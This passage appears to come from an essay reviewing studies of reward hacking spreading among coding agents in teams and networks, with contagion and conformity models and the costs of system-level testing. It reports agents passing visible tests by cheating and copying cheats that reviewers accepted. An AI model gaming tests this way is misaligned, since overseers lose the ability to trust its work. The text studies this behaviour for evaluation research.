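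Some of the difference between agents working alone and agents in teams came from their instructions rather than from teammates. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without it.

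A later experiment therefore gives a fairer estimate of the effect of one cheat. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, up from 44% with none. For gpt-4.1 the rate rose from 9% to 86%, while for gpt-5.6-terra it was 17% without the cheat and 58% with it. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

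Rejecting cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents seem to treat a cheat's acceptance as permission, and they can also learn a working method from its code. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that both the acceptance and the code matter.

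Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, with nothing marked as accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Cheating was more common among those with a cheating neighbour (44%) than among the rest (2%). This gap is weaker evidence that agents cheat because their neighbours do than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid controlled only where the cheating started. After that, which agents had cheating neighbours depended on how the cheating had already spread.

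Warnings from the honest agents slowed the spread. After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated in the networks with warnings, compared with 30% in those without. In teams, a warning worked much better before the system accepted a cheat than afterwards. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat the system had not yet marked, and 82% copied one it had accepted.

### Is a simulated teammate enough?

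Vaid concludes that tests of isolated agents miss this kind of misbehaviour. An agent-centric evaluator can reply that the tendency to copy is a property of each agent, and that Vaid's own method shows how to test for it. In many of the experiments the "teammate" was only a file, and a single agent read it and submitted its code. The agent's policy was the same with and without the file. Tests of the agent alone missed the problem because they left out an important kind of input, which evaluators can add.

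This reply is right about whether an agent will copy. How far cheating spreads also depends on who sees whose work, but individual tests can help to predict that too. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied chains in which each agent sees $k$ earlier submissions that passed an automated check. Let $x_t$ be the fraction of those submissions that cheated. When $x_t$ is small,

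$$x_{t+1} \approx R\,x_t, \qquad\qquad R = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the probability that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among the $k$ submissions, and $u_0$ is the probability that it passes when it sees no cheats. The proof assumes that agents see a random sample of earlier work, respond in a fixed way, and never cheat without an example. Cheating grows if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if $R$ is below 1.

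Suppose $k$ is 5 and $\theta_1$ is 0.1. If agents pass 80% of the time without cheating, $R$ is 0.625 and cheating dies out. If the problems are harder and agents pass only 40% of the time, $R$ is 1.25 and cheating spreads, because there is less honest work to dilute it. The agents are equally inclined to copy in both cases. The evaluator can measure both probabilities one agent at a time, but to predict whether cheating will spread, the evaluator also has to know how the system shares work and how hard its problems are.

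Two studies of simpler groups support the same approach. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeatedly told language models how a group divided between two opinions and asked which one they supported. Let $m$ run from −1, when everyone holds opinion B, to 1, when everyone holds opinion A. The probability of choosing A closely followed

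$$P(m) = \tfrac12\big\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\big\}$$

where $\beta$ measures conformity and $h$ measures the model's own preference for A. With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 60% of the time. But in a large group where more than about 60% start with B, conformity wins and about 97% end up supporting B. With $\beta = 1$, the group would return to a majority for A. In simulations with nine models, this theory correctly separated most groups that stayed with the opinion they would normally reject from those that didn't.

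De Marzo and colleagues conclude that the alignment of individual agents doesn't guarantee the alignment of the group. That is true if an evaluator only tests an agent when opinion is evenly divided. But they predict the group's behaviour from how individual agents respond to the full range of majorities, so testing individual agents across that range can reveal much about the group.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeatedly paired agents with different partners and had each pair try to choose the same word. They recorded how one model responded to every possible memory of earlier rounds, then used these records to simulate groups. The simulations closely matched groups of real language models. Groups sometimes settled on the word that agents were initially less likely to choose, and the individual responses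 were enough to predict this outcome.

It is hard to know which inputs to simulate. Vaid found that agents copied cheats by other AI agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. A test that used only the experimenters' cheats would have made the agents look much safer. Testing only first attempts can also mislead. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 copied cheats less than 1% of the time on its first submission, but in up to 30% of the cases where it had to retry after failing.

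Some inputs exist only because agents have already interacted. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, as one cheat passed along a chain of agents, the code gained more persuasive justifications. When GPT-5.5 was shown five examples and could revise failed work, it adopted the original cheat in about 5% of cases and the version from the sixth step in about 25%. An evaluator could show the later version to a single agent, but only after running the chain to produce it. This is a better argument for testing whole systems than the fact that agents behave differently around other agents.

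### What system-level tests cost

The number of systems to test grows very quickly. If any of six models can fill each role in a team of four, there are 1,296 possible line-ups. Testing each one 84 times, Vaid's usual number of runs per condition, would take 108,864 runs for one task and one way of sharing work. Testing each of the six models alone on that task would take 504 runs in total. Group size matters too. Flint and colleagues found that outcomes became fully predictable in groups of two for one combination of model and words, but only in groups of around 10,000 for another.

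It is also hard to tell which part of a system caused a result. Vaid's teams seemed to cheat spontaneously until a further experiment traced the cheating to the sentence about acceptance. Some agents in the networks also cheated before any of their neighbours had. To find out why, Vaid ran another experiment, in which large teams with an empty record almost never cheated, but 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. Vaid found both causes by changing what individual agents saw, so people who test whole systems may also need agent-level tests to explain the results.

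Finally, results from one system may not carry over to another. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The ranking of models can also change. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments, but Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied often and GPT-5.5 rarely did on first attempts. The two studies used different versions of Claude and different kinds of cheat, so nobody can yet say how much of the reversal comes from the models and how much from the systems around them.
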